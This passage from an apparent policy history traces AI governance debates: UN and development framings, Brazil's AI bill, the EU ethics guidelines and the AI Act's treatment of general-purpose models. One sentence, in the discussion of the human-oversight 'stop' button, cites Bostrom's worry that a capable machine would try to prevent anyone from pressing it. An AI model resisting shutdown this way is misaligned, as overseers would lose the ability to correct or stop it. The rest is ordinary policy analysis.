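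These texts closely match development organisations' priorities, but that is weak evidence that the organisations persuaded anyone. UNESCO organised the drafting of its Recommendation, and the ITU is part of the UN system that the Compact instructs. Developing countries also form a majority in the General Assembly and had asked for technology and finance long before the debate about AI. The access framing would probably have prevailed without a campaign. Campaigners against extraction had no such advantage, because few governments wanted to restrict an industry they were trying to attract. The policy brief *Pathways to inclusion* argues that civil society from the "Global Majority", a term for people outside the rich West, is underrepresented where the critical decisions are made.

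### Brazil's unfinished law

Brazil offers a better test of influence because campaigners opposed one bill and supported another. The first, Bill 21/2020, contained few duties, and industry favoured it. *Brazilian Civil Society's Long Fight for Human Rights in AI Governance*, published by CIVICUS, a global alliance of civil society groups, credits campaigners' pressure with persuading the Senate to hold hearings on a substitute. The campaigners included Coalizão Direitos na Rede, a coalition of 51 academic and civil society organisations, which sent proposals to the Senate's committee of legal experts in July 2022. The second bill, Bill 2338/2023, followed the next year and would ban systems of excessive risk, require impact assessments for high-risk ones, and let people demand an explanation of an important decision and contest it.

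The sequence of events supports the campaigners' account, and the coalition's proposals predate the bill. But the EU had published its own draft law in April 2021, and CIVICUS notes that the two laws are similar. Brazilian legal experts could have copied the tiers of risk from the EU draft without any local campaign. CIVICUS also relies heavily on one law professor, Yasmin Curzi, who supported the stronger approach, and it can overstate civil society's successes. Its *AI and Civil Society* lists a ban on fully autonomous weapons among those achieved at the UN, but no such ban exists there. Most likely, the coalition helped to stop the weak bill, and much of the replacement's design came from Europe.

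Campaigners also lost parts of the new bill before the Senate passed it unanimously in December 2024. Under pressure from technology companies, senators left social media recommendation systems off the high-risk list. They also removed most references to "information integrity" after companies and opposition politicians equated the phrase with censorship. Curzi pointed out that companies could afford to send people to Brasília constantly, while most campaign groups were based elsewhere and struggled to pay lawyers. Access to the hearings was unequal too. Time'i Assurini, the only indigenous person to speak at a hearing, did so in October 2023 thanks to civil society, according to a text that UNESCO published.

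The extraction argument had its clearest effect on copyright. Brazil's bill would make companies pay for protected works used to train commercial AI. The Rio Times' *Brazil A.I. Copyright Law Could Deter Investment, Critics Warn* reports that artists accused AI companies of extracting value from human creativity without paying, while industry warned that training would move abroad. Kenya had faced the same threat over moderation. Artists had a legal advantage over Nairobi's labellers, however, because artists own what the models learn from, while someone who labels another person's text owns nothing that a copyright law could protect.

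The bill has been in the lower house ever since. The house's leaders planned a vote for 27 May 2026, but political deadlock and the coming election prevented it, according to the law firm TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026). By October the house was considering the bill together with 37 other proposals, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). One committee had meanwhile approved a rival bill.

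### Whether to spread powerful AI or restrict it

Existential-risk groups also wanted international institutions, generally something like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The new body would have the power to check large computing centres and enforce limits on the models trained there. Development organisations wanted an institution that would provide computing power to people who lacked it.

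A hypothetical calculation shows why existential-risk groups feared wide distribution of AI models. Suppose each holder of a very powerful model has a 0.1 percent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, by accident or on purpose, independently of the others. With *n* holders, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a given year is 1 − 0.999^*n*, which is about 1 percent for ten holders and 63 percent for a thousand. Someone who accepts these assumptions will want few holders, however unfair that is.

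A development economist could reject the 0.1 percent figure because nobody has data for it, or point to what the calculation omits. If ten companies in two countries control a technology that everyone needs, other countries must accept the companies' terms, as Uganda did with its health data. The calculation also omits benefits such as a better diagnosis or a cash payment that reaches the right village. These save lives now, so delay causes deaths too.

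The conflict is sharpest over the largest models and the chips used to train them. In January 2025 the US government issued a rule that capped exports of advanced chips to most of the world, including India, Brazil and Kenya, largely to keep them from reaching China. It withdrew the rule four months later. Safety limits on computing power would also restrict poorer countries' access as a side effect, unless they guaranteed those countries a share. Critics of extraction had less reason to object to such limits, because the small, task-specific models that Varon and her co-authors preferred would fall far below any plausible cap. These critics would lose little from a ban on the largest training runs, but they distrusted the people proposing it. Just Security's essay complained that many signatories of the 2023 letter asking for a pause were building the technology themselves.

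The groups also disagreed about who should decide. A limit on the most powerful models needs the consent of the few countries that can build them, which favours small negotiations. The long failure to agree a treaty on autonomous weapons, where one state could block the rest, suggests the risk of including every country. But a small group can also decide to do nothing. According to Senado Notícias, the American and Chinese presidents ruled out regulating AI when they met in late September 2026. Countries excluded from such talks then have only their own laws, and Brazil's politicians concentrate on nearer dangers. Experts there discuss loss of human control, but the emphasis is on disinformation, discrimination and jobs, according to GDA's *Brasil foca mais em risco imediato do que no ‘existencial’*, reprinted from *O Globo*.

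### New Delhi and the UN's scientific panel

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. It was the first summit in the series begun at Bletchley to be held in a developing country. The organisers made access the main theme, and safety was one subject among several. There were working groups on sharing computing power and data, and more than 80 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration that included a voluntary charter on spreading AI more widely.

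Brazilian campaigners had hoped that a summit in India would also advance the rest of their agenda. Data Privacy Brasil's *From Participation to Agenda-Setting* complains that industrial policy dominated and technology companies got a high-level platform, while debates about rights remained marginal. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, was among the few who called for a more substantial discussion of global governance. Data Privacy Brasil is an interested party, but its complaint fits the earlier pattern, in which governments readily accepted the argument about access but avoided the one about exploitation.

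The UN panel gives poorer countries a more permanent place. The General Assembly created it in August 2025, as agreed in the Compact, and appointed its 40 members the following February over American objections. The members serve as individuals, and no country may have more than two. They assess the opportunities and risks of non-military AI. The scientific report commissioned at Bletchley is narrower and concentrates on the dangers of general-purpose AI. The panel's reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the panel can estimate how many countries lack the chips to train a model but cannot order anyone to share them.

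## From ethics guidelines to banned uses in Brussels (2018–April 2021)

The European Commission can propose binding laws, unlike the UN's scientific panel, which can only advise governments. On AI, though, the Commission began by setting up a High-Level Expert Group in June 2018 to write voluntary ethics guidelines. By April 2021 it was proposing to ban some uses of AI, and EDRi, the Brussels network of digital-rights groups, claimed much of the credit.

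### An expert group with half its seats for industry

The group had 52 members. According to slides that Metzinger (2019), a German philosopher in the group, prepared for a meeting at the European Parliament, 23 came from companies, 19 from universities and 10 from civil society. In *No red lines*, an article that AlgorithmWatch published in English, Klöver and Fanta also counted lobby associations as industry, which brought its total to 26, half the group. The companies included Google, Airbus and IBM. The German software company SAP had an employee in the group, and the group's chairman, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, sat on SAP's supervisory board. Only four members were ethics specialists, and no academic expert on data protection took part.

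Access Now and the European consumer organisation BEUC had seats. Jaan Tallinn, who had helped fund the Future of Life Institute's first conference, also had one.

The group published its guidelines in April 2019. They called for "trustworthy AI", meaning AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and set out seven requirements, including human oversight, privacy, transparency and accountability. A checklist gave developers questions to answer on each requirement, but companies faced no penalty for ignoring the guidelines.

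### How the red lines disappeared

Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, an algorithm developer at the online clothes shop Zalando, were responsible for drafting "red lines", things nobody should do with AI in Europe. Klöver and Fanta report that their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automatic identification by face recognition, and AI systems that hide what they are. Metzinger wrote in *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019 that the list also covered, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control.

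A ban on such AI would have addressed two very different framings of AI risk. It would have protected benefits claimants, who cannot contest a score that nobody can explain, and it would have covered the uncontrollable systems that existential-risk groups feared. But it was far too broad to enforce as written. Engineers cannot fully explain how most modern machine-learning systems reach their results, so a strict reading might have outlawed software that finds tumours in X-rays. Companies had a fair objection to this item, whatever their motives for opposing the others.

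The group weakened the list over successive drafts. The law firm Freshfields, in *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, reported that a leaked early version had a section called "Red Lines", naming uses that "should not happen on EU-territory". The version released for public comment, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), listed similar items under the heading "critical concerns" and noted that members disagreed about how serious they were. The final text did not contain the words "red lines" or "non-negotiable".

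The drafts do not show who was responsible. Metzinger blamed the industry members. Ursula Pachl of BEUC gave Klöver and Fanta a similar account and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the lobby group Digitaleurope, who declined to comment. Later academic papers, such as *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) and *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), repeat what members had said, so they add no independent evidence.

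Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, described the process differently. In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), she pointed out that the group had to adopt its documents by consensus, so no faction could impose its views. Every member signed, and nobody used the right to attach a dissenting opinion. She also wrote that opinions on the most controversial points often did not divide between industry, academia and civil society.

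The consensus rule stopped industry from forcing text into the guidelines, but it also made it easy for any large bloc to keep text out, as Metzinger and Pachl complained. The rules allowed a vote if consensus failed, but nobody could easily outvote half the group. A trace of the red lines remains in the guidelines, which state that where "no ethically acceptable trade-offs" exist, a system should not go ahead in that form, but a developer could accept this and still decide that its own product was acceptable.

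### Ethicists against long-term risk

The December 2018 draft contained a short section on "potential longer-term concerns". The section used expected-value reasoning, much like that of existential-risk groups, to urge investment in studying unlikely but very harmful scenarios. One example was a general AI that repeatedly improves itself, which a footnote warned might "lose alignment with human values" even if its designers had built those values in carefully. Another was artificial consciousness, which could create large amounts of suffering in machines.

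Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to leave the group if the section stayed, so industry was not the main obstacle here. The section shrank to a footnote recording that some members took such risks seriously and many others considered them unrealistic. According to Smuha, no subject caused more argument, and the group was still debating it in the last hour of its last meeting. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had helped Metzinger with some of the proposed text, and in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) he shared Metzinger's disappointment that it came to nothing.

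Existential-risk arguments therefore suffered their first serious defeat in Brussels two years before the draft law, partly because people who worked on AI ethics opposed them.

### The charge of "ethics washing"

Metzinger called the exercise "ethics washing", which he defined in his slides as organising ethical debates to delay, avoid or replace regulation. In a *Tagesspiegel* article, excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he described the guidelines as "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague". He also thought that "trustworthy AI" made no sense, because only people can be trustworthy, and that reliable software would make a dishonest government more effective at behaving badly. Yet he signed the guidelines and called them the best in the world on the subject.

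Access Now, in a similar position, criticised the guidelines more mildly. In a joint statement with BEUC and the consumer group ANEC, Access Now (2019) supported them but called them only a first step. As in the Toronto Declaration, it preferred enforceable human rights law. *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* reports that Access Now's policy analyst Daniel Leufer later said the organisation had called out industry's dominance and pushed for red lines inside the group. It also reports that Access Now takes some money from technology companies. By staying in the group, Access Now could influence the text, but its signature also made the guidelines look more widely supported than they were.

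Events only partly support Metzinger's charge. The group was also supposed to recommend legislation, and it suspended that work in November 2018 to finish the guidelines. The delay suited companies that opposed new laws, but the deadline explains it well enough, because the Commission had given a very large group nine months to write the guidelines.

The guidelines did not replace legislation, if that was what companies hoped. In June 2019 the same group, with the same industry members, recommended a ban on the mass scoring of individuals. It also asked the Commission to consider compulsory record-keeping, audits and advance checks for systems that could significantly affect people's lives. Access Now complained that even these recommendations fell short of what human rights required. In July Ursula von der Leyen, the incoming Commission president, promised to propose legislation on AI within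 her first 100 days. The eventual proposal's duties for high-risk systems, such as human oversight, good data and technical robustness, closely resembled the requirements in the voluntary guidelines.

### A White Paper without bans

In February 2020, about 80 days into von der Leyen's term, her Commission published a White Paper, a document that sets out policy options for consultation, rather than a law. A draft that leaked in January had raised the possibility of banning face recognition in public places for three to five years. The published version dropped this idea and called for a broad European debate instead. It proposed no bans, but it did propose checks before sale for high-risk systems. A system would normally count as high-risk only if both the sector and the particular use were risky.

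Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another ethicist in the expert group, welcomed the idea of checks before sale. But in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published in Tagesspiegel Background, they argued that the division by sector was too crude, since developers could bring anything outside the listed sectors into Europe unchecked. They also objected that the White Paper ignored autonomous weapons. The Commission had published it without waiting for the group's final work, and members learned about it from the press. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh concluded that the group's few ethicists had been a "fig leaf". But if the Commission paid so little attention to the group, the industry members had also gained less from their seats than Metzinger's earlier account implied.

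Governments also pushed for lighter rules. In October 2020 Denmark and more than a dozen other member states warned the Commission against classing too many systems as high-risk. Leufer and Ella Jakubowska of EDRi replied in an article summarised in *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021). The summary argues that this approach would make it harder for already marginalised people to question the systems used on them, and criticises the governments for drawing no red lines.

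### Letters and a citizens' initiative

EDRi had already rejected the Commission's vocabulary in its 2020 response to the consultation, *Can the EU make AI "trustworthy"?*, which argued that the EU could not, but could make AI just. In late 2020 EDRi and its allies launched Reclaim Your Face, a campaign to ban biometric mass surveillance, the indiscriminate monitoring of people through their faces or other bodily features. In January 2021 more than 60 organisations wrote to the Commission asking for red lines in the coming law, and in March, 116 members of the European Parliament wrote in support. Von der Leyen acknowledged that for uses "simply incompatible with fundamental rights", the Commission "may need to go further" than it had planned.

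Reclaim Your Face also used a European citizens' initiative, a formal petition that asks the Commission to propose a law. The European Commission (2021) registered it on 7 January, and the campaign began collecting signatures the next month. The initiative needed a million signatures, with minimum numbers in at least seven countries. It had 78,092 when it closed on 1 August 2022, almost 30,000 of them from Germany.

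The initiative failed as a petition, but the final signature count is a poor measure of its effect on the April 2021 proposal, because the Commission published that proposal only two months after collection began. Registration could have had an earlier effect. EDRi argues that it forced the Commission to admit publicly that biometric mass surveillance was within its powers. That claim is true but modest, because the Commission must register any initiative that meets the legal conditions, even if it disagrees with the demand.

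### What the Commission proposed to ban

The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. Article 5 contained four bans. Two covered manipulation: influencing people without their awareness, and exploiting weaknesses due to age or disability. Both applied only where the practice was likely to cause physical or psychological harm. The third ban covered social scoring by public authorities. The fourth covered live remote biometric identification by police in public places, except to search for particular victims, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or find suspects in serious crimes.

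The bans were narrow. The Commission's example for the first ban was an inaudible sound that would make lorry drivers work longer than was safe. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* compared this to a cross between a *Black Mirror* episode and EU working-time rules. Police could still run recorded video through face-recognition software, and private companies could still scan crowds, subject to data protection law.

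Metzinger's list of 2018 provides a useful comparison.

| Use of AI | Metzinger's red lines | Draft guidelines, December 2018 | White Paper, February 2020 | Proposal, April 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring of citizens | Off limits | Critical concern | No ban | Banned for public authorities |
| Face recognition in public | Off limits | Critical concern | High-risk, further debate | Live police use banned, with exceptions |
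| AI posing as a human | Off limits | Critical concern | Duty to inform people | Duty to inform people |
| Autonomous weapons | Off limits | Critical concern | Not covered | Not covered |
| AI beyond human understanding and control | Off limits in principle | Partly, under long-term concerns | Human oversight if high-risk | Human oversight if high-risk |

The table shows that the two best-known bans had appeared in Brussels documents before Reclaim Your Face existed. The idea alone was not enough, since the Commission knew about it in early 2020 and still proposed no bans.

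Metzinger thought the arms lobby had kept weapons out. In an interview in Forschung & Lehre's *Geist aus der Flasche* (2021), he complained that the Commission had excluded the subject in a single sentence. He offered no evidence for the lobby's role. A simpler explanation is that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and some members of the expert group had wanted to leave weapons to national governments.

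### Would the bans exist without the campaign?

EDRi's *From 'trustworthy AI' to curtailing harmful uses* reports that several Commission staff said, publicly and privately, that Article 5 would not have been included without civil society's campaigning. It also quotes a member of the cabinet of Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner for digital policy, on NGOs' effect on the proposal: "I would not have imagined this a year ago".

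This is EDRi's best evidence, since officials seldom credit lobbyists. But EDRi does not name the officials, and it is reporting praise of itself. Commission officials might also exaggerate a little to a group whose support would be useful in the coming negotiations.

The evidence from wording is weaker. EDRi lists phrases of its own that it found in the proposal, such as "perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination" and access to "essential private services". Lawyers who work on discrimination use similar language, so the Commission could have found it elsewhere. More importantly, those two phrases come from the proposal's explanation of why hiring and credit systems are high-risk, so they may show that EDRi influenced the high-risk list, but they aren't evidence about Article 5. Neither is the public database of high-risk systems, which EDRi presents as a partial answer to Access Now's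 call for a register.

Other institutions were asking for similar things. In June 2020 the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, backed a moratorium on automated recognition in public spaces. The Supervisor and the national authorities jointly called for a full ban in June 2021, after the proposal. Parliament called in January 2021 for a ban on intrusive social scoring by public authorities. Von der Leyen had promised a law, but not bans, before EDRi's campaign began.

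These causes are hard to separate from the campaign. EDRi counts Parliament's reports among its own successes because some took up its recommendations, and the 116 members wrote explicitly in support of the NGOs' letter. If campaigners persuaded Parliament and Parliament persuaded the Commission, both deserve credit. But members of Parliament had their own reasons to care about surveillance, and many were not persuaded. EDRi says "almost half" of Parliament supported the campaign in a key vote, but the figure was 283 of 705 members, or 40 percent.

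Civil society's influence probably differed from one ban to another. Social scoring was easy to ban because Europeans associated it with China and few European companies would lose money. The expert group and Parliament had both asked for a ban, so the Commission would probably have proposed one even without pressure from campaigners. The bans on manipulation did not match any of Reclaim Your Face's demands.

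EDRi's claim is strongest on face recognition. Many governments wanted their police to have it, and the Commission had already backed away from a moratorium once. A draft leaked a week before publication would have required official authorisation for remote biometric identification and included only a more general ban on indiscriminate surveillance. Forty members of Parliament wrote to ask for an outright ban on biometric surveillance in public. Six days later, the published proposal listed live police use among the banned practices in Article 5. The leaked text may already have been out of date, so the letter may have changed nothing. Still, it is hard to see who would have pushed the Commission this far if digital-rights groups had not spent the previous year making face recognition the test of whether the law had any red lines.

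The campaign achieved this with much less access than its opponents. *Byte by byte*, by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that industry accounted for 56 percent of the meetings on AI that members of Parliament registered between 2019 and 2022, and civil society for 13 percent.

### What existential-risk groups asked for

Existential-risk groups took part in the 2020 consultation, but their submissions used little of the language of existential-risk theory. Belfield, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), writing for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in *Response to the European Commission's consultation on AI*, welcomed the Commission's plan for rules that it called an "ecosystem of trust". The Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of Bostrom's institute at Oxford, also supported the plan. Its *Consultation on the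 European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* argued that the measures could reduce risks to Europeans' "safety and rights", and that accidents and misuse might destroy the public trust on which the industry depended. The Future of Life Institute also submitted comments, in which it introduced itself by citing its Asilomar principles and its support for safety research.

A digital-rights group or many companies could have agreed with most of this. The researchers may have chosen moderate language because talk of superintelligence had just failed in the expert group, or because they thought ordinary safety rules were the most useful thing a law could provide in 2020. Either way, they were supporting a plan the Commission already had, so any influence on the proposal is almost impossible to detect.

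The proposal hardly addressed the concerns particular to these groups. It had no rules on self-improving systems or on the most capable models. It classified AI by intended purpose, so a language model that could do many things was not high-risk unless someone supplied it for a use on the list, such as sorting job applications. OpenAI had released GPT-3, a model of this kind, ten months before the proposal.

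The closest match was the duty of human oversight, which required that the people supervising a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. This would help a welfare office whose software had started producing absurd scores, but it did not address Bostrom's worry that a capable enough machine would try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.

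## How general-purpose AI entered the AI Act (April 2021–April 2023)

The Commission's proposal had no rules for models like GPT-3, which could write advertisements, answer medical questions or summarise job applications. Over the next two years, national governments explicitly exempted such models, then agreed that the models' developers should have duties. Digital-rights groups and existential-risk groups both wanted those duties and signed a joint letter in October 2022.

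### How a model could have no intended purpose

The proposal classified a system by its "intended purpose", meaning the use that its provider (the company that developed it and put it on the market) described in instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works for software that detects skin cancer, but a language model's developer may describe no particular use. The model would then not be classified as high-risk, even if hundreds of companies built hiring tools on it.

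This was partly deliberate. *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine* (Schyns, 2023), a report for Corporate Europe Observatory, quotes Council minutes in which the Commission saw no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) traces this view to the scandals of the late 2010s. COMPAS and Cambridge Analytica both relied on fairly ordinary statistics, and lawmakers came to think of AI as software that becomes dangerous through bad data or a sensitive setting. The White Paper of February 2020 took this approach, and the Commission kept it in 2021 despite the release of GPT-3.

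If Boine and Rolnick are right, campaigners helped create the gap by making COMPAS the best-known example of harmful AI. But they also point out that EU product-safety law already used the idea of intended purpose. The Commission might well have written the same text even if ProPublica had never investigated COMPAS.

A hypothetical case in Mozilla's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022) shows why the gap mattered. An employer asks job applicants for writing samples and pays to use another company's language model to summarise them. To improve the summaries, the employer fine-tunes the model (trains it further) on earlier applicants' samples. The summaries then turn out to be less favourable to people with Muslim names. Equality law already let a rejected applicant sue the employer, but the AI Act would determine who had to look for the problem beforehand.

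Under the Commission's proposal, the employer would become the provider and take on all of a provider's duties. The employer could not fulfil some of them, because it would have no access to the original training data or the model's design. The developer, which had both, would have no duties.

### From an exemption to postponed duties

The Council's presidency rotates every six months, and three presidencies rewrote this part of the law. In November 2021, Slovenia added Article 52a, under which selling a general-purpose system would not by itself bring the system under the Act, and anyone who used one for a regulated purpose would count as its provider. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) reproduces the accompanying explanation that such systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose". Slovenia's progress report, the Council of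 the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), justified the change on the grounds that a developer might have little or no influence over whether a product built on its technology complied.

France reversed this in May 2022. Its text, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022), replaced Article 52a with Articles 4a to 4c. If a general-purpose system might be used for a high-risk purpose, its developer would have to manage risks, check the training data, write technical documentation, test for accuracy, and give information to companies that built on the system. France left out the duties on record-keeping and human oversight, which depend more on how a customer uses the system.

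The French text had large exceptions, though. It exempted small and medium-sized companies, and a larger developer could avoid the duties by excluding high-risk uses in its instructions, as long as it did so in good faith and had no sufficient reason to expect misuse. Developers would also assess their own compliance.

According to minutes that Schyns obtained, some governments welcomed the French plan and others wanted general-purpose AI left out of the Act altogether. The Czech presidency's compromise became the Council's position (Council of the EU, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022)). The high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted, studied the likely effects and decided how to adapt them. The Commission would have up to 18 months after the Act entered into force to do this. Developers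 could still avoid the requirements by excluding all high-risk uses.

| Draft or demand | Duties of the model's developer | Duties of the employer |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, April 2021 | None | All of a provider's duties |
| Slovenia, November 2021 | None, explicitly | All of a provider's duties |
| France, May 2022 | Most high-risk requirements, unless it is a small company or excludes high-risk uses | A provider's duties, with information from the developer |
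| Joint letter, October 2022 | All high-risk requirements | Human oversight and checks specific to hiring |
| Council, December 2022 | High-risk requirements as adapted later by the Commission, unless it excludes all high-risk uses | A provider's duties, with information from the developer |

Under the exclusion clause, the developer in Mozilla's case could have forbidden customers to use the model for hiring or any other high-risk purpose and kept selling it to employers. A regulator could object that the developer had reason to expect misuse, but would need evidence. Until someone collected it, the employer alone would again have to find a bias that it could not trace.

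### The case for regulating uses, not models

Google and Microsoft argued that a general-purpose model becomes dangerous only when someone uses it for a dangerous purpose. A model that harmlessly writes birthday poems may threaten people's rights when an employer uses it to choose staff. Google wrote in a July 2022 paper to the Commission, quoted by Schyns, that general-purpose systems "are not themselves high-risk". On this view, the original proposal had no gap, because it regulated the employer, whose use of the model created the risk.

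The companies also argued that a developer could not comply. Microsoft told the Czech presidency that it was impossible to meet any of the high-risk requirements without knowing a tool's purpose. Mozilla's example supports part of this argument. A proper test for unfair hiring depends on the job, the applicants and how the employer uses the summaries, none of which the developer knows. The developer also hasn't seen the writing samples that the employer used for fine-tuning, so it cannot check them for bias.

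The US government took the same position in October 2022 in a "non-paper", an informal statement of its views. Euractiv's *The US unofficial position on upcoming EU Artificial Intelligence rules* reports that the document went to the Commission and selected officials in EU capitals. According to Open Future's *US government AI Act non-paper argues against obligations on GPAI providers* (2022), the US government warned that applying the risk-management duties to every developer would be burdensome and "in some cases impossible", because developers may know little about how customers use their systems.

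Another objection was that if most customers used a model for harmless tasks, they would all pay for checks that only a few of them needed. Open Future's *BSA publishes open letter on GPAI* (2022) describes a letter in which ten European software associations added that the French plan would burden people who publish open-source software. Mozilla wanted developers to have duties but shared this concern, so it proposed exempting non-commercial open-source models if their developers published the information that others needed to comply.

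These arguments justify limiting a developer's duties but not removing them. The developer cannot test a hiring tool it has never seen, but it can record what was in the training data and test the model for common prejudices. The employer can do little to document that data and may lack the skill to test the model. In Mozilla's example, the bias could come from the original training or from the fine-tuning, and each company can properly examine only its own part, so Mozilla wanted to divide the duties. The trade association Digitaleurope preferred to let companies settle such matters by contract, but a small employer has little power to demand training records from Google.

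Small companies also disagreed about who represented them. Sebastiano Toffaletti, head of the European Digital SME Alliance, told Schyns that large technology companies had asked some firms in his network to sign the software industry's letter. The alliance advised them not to sign because they would take on the duties that the developers avoided. Allied for Startups, whose sponsors include Google and Microsoft, signed the letter and replied that many European start-ups develop general-purpose AI themselves.

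Schyns's report is a campaign document and makes mistakes, such as blaming SyRI for false accusations against families, apparently confusing it with the Dutch childcare-benefits scandal. But it quotes company papers and official minutes released under freedom-of-information rules, which are good evidence of what the companies wanted. They are weaker evidence for the report's conclusion that lobbying caused the Council's delay, because governments that disagreed among themselves also had reason to postpone the details.

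### What FLI asked for

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) opened a Brussels office in mid-2021 and published its first paper on the draft law that August. A summary headed *FutureOfLifeInstitute2021PositionPaperAIAct* lists three recommendations: account for AI's full and future risks, protect fundamental rights better, and boost European innovation. Its example of a risk, which a digital-rights group could also have chosen, was GPT-3's tendency to link Muslims with shootings and bombs.

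The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (May 2022) made more specific proposals. Developers would have to meet the high-risk requirements "to the fullest extent possible", assess foreseeable misuse and keep looking for new risks after release. An independent body would have to assess each system before it went on sale. A company that adapted a model for a high-risk use would become a provider alongside the developer.

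FLI wanted the law to define general-purpose AI by what a system can do. In the paper's example, software that can identify both skin cancer and potholes has two intended purposes, whereas a general-purpose system may have many, as well as uses that nobody intended. The French definition instead covered systems that the provider intended to perform general functions. A company could therefore influence its own classification by marketing a very capable model for a narrow purpose.

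Much of FLI's reasoning was commercial. Most developers were large American or Chinese companies, while many of the companies adapting their models would be small European ones. An exemption for developers would therefore move the cost to Europe. FLI took this argument from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI.

ALLAI (2023) also warned that if fewer models inform more decisions, their errors could become structural. Suppose that hiring tools each wrongly reject one in five qualified applicants, and a qualified person applies to five employers. If the employers use unrelated tools that make independent mistakes, the chance of five wrongful rejections is 0.2⁵, or about one in 3,000. If all five tools share a model and make the same mistakes, the chance is one in five. No single employer would notice the difference, because each would see the same error rate in either case.

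This argument is a good answer to Google's claim that risk arises only in use. Each use may be tolerable even if the shared model does serious harm overall, and only the developer can correct the error for everyone.

### Ten organisations sign one letter

On 25 October 2022, ten organisations sent members of the European Parliament a letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022), which asked for duties on developers of general-purpose AI before their systems reach the market. The signatories were Access Now, Bits of Freedom, Electronic Frontier Norway, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, EDRi, FLI, Homo Digitalis, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, Panoptykon and The Future Society. Most were digital-rights or civil-liberties groups. The Future Society, an AI governance think tank, was closer to FLI.

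The letter lists the signatories alphabetically and names no leader. Future of Life Institute's *FLI October 2022 Newsletter* (2022) reports only that FLI "joined nine other" organisations. But much of the text appears to come from FLI. The letter's definition of general-purpose AI is almost word for word the one that FLI researchers and academic co-authors had published three weeks earlier. FLI's May paper also contains the letter's list of applications built on one model, from chatbots to spambots, and its passage about systems that had "already caused alarm" by spreading extremist content.

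The letter dropped the argument about small European businesses in FLI's paper and instead objected that customers could not make a model safe if they had no control over its design. It also dropped FLI's demand for an independent assessment. But developers would have to meet all the high-risk requirements, without the qualifier "to the fullest extent possible". Companies using the models would remain responsible for human oversight, records and any extra testing their own use required.

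The letter's examples of harm include anti-Muslim bias, leaked personal data and encouragement of self-harm, and it closes with an appeal to protect people from "manipulative, biased or discriminatory systems". It does not mention extinction or loss of control. FLI had used similar examples since 2021, which made this framing easy to adopt. The digital-rights groups therefore did not have to endorse FLI's theory of AI risk, which some of them distrusted, and FLI did not have to give it up.

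The signatories did agree, but only on a narrow range of issues. Their letter did not include demands for a right to complain, compensation for a rejected applicant or a ban on any kind of model. Raising those demands would have forced them to discuss whom they most wanted to protect.

### The brief of April 2023

A larger group made the same demand the following spring, weeks after FLI's letter calling for a pause in training. In *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*, Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) argued that developers should be accountable throughout a model's life. Timnit Gebru and Alex Hanna worked at the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West at the AI Now Institute. Gebru had co-written the Gender Shades audit and later lost her job at Google after writing a paper on the harms of large language models.

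The brief was most critical of the Council's exclusion clause. It compared a developer's disclaimer to a privacy notice, which companies rely on even though it rarely tells people how their data is used. The brief argued that developers should always be responsible for their choice of training data, because they make that choice whatever uses their instructions permit. It also warned against relying on a few standard tests, because a model can be accurate on average but much less accurate for a minority.

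The brief goes too far in stating that certain harms, such as hate speech and the exposure of private information, "can only be addressed" in the original model. A company building a product can filter out some offensive text or remove applicants' names before they reach the model. But such measures are incomplete, and someone who does not know what the model learned has to guess what to filter. These limits are enough to support the case for duties on developers.

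According to the Mozilla Foundation, 57 people and institutions signed in support. They included AlgorithmWatch, Daniel Leufer of Access Now, and Abeba Birhane, who had warned about Western technology companies in Africa. But they also included Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, which works on extinction risk; six staff members of the Centre for the Governance of AI; Haydn Belfield and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh from Cambridge; and Olle Häggström, who had wanted the EU's ethics guidelines to cover long-term risks. FLI is not on the list.

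This is better evidence of agreement than the October letter, because critics of existential-risk arguments wrote the text and people who accepted those arguments still signed it. It does not show that the institutions were allies. The Centre for the Governance of AI is not listed among the institutional signatories, so its staff who signed were probably expressing their own views.

### Power or surprise

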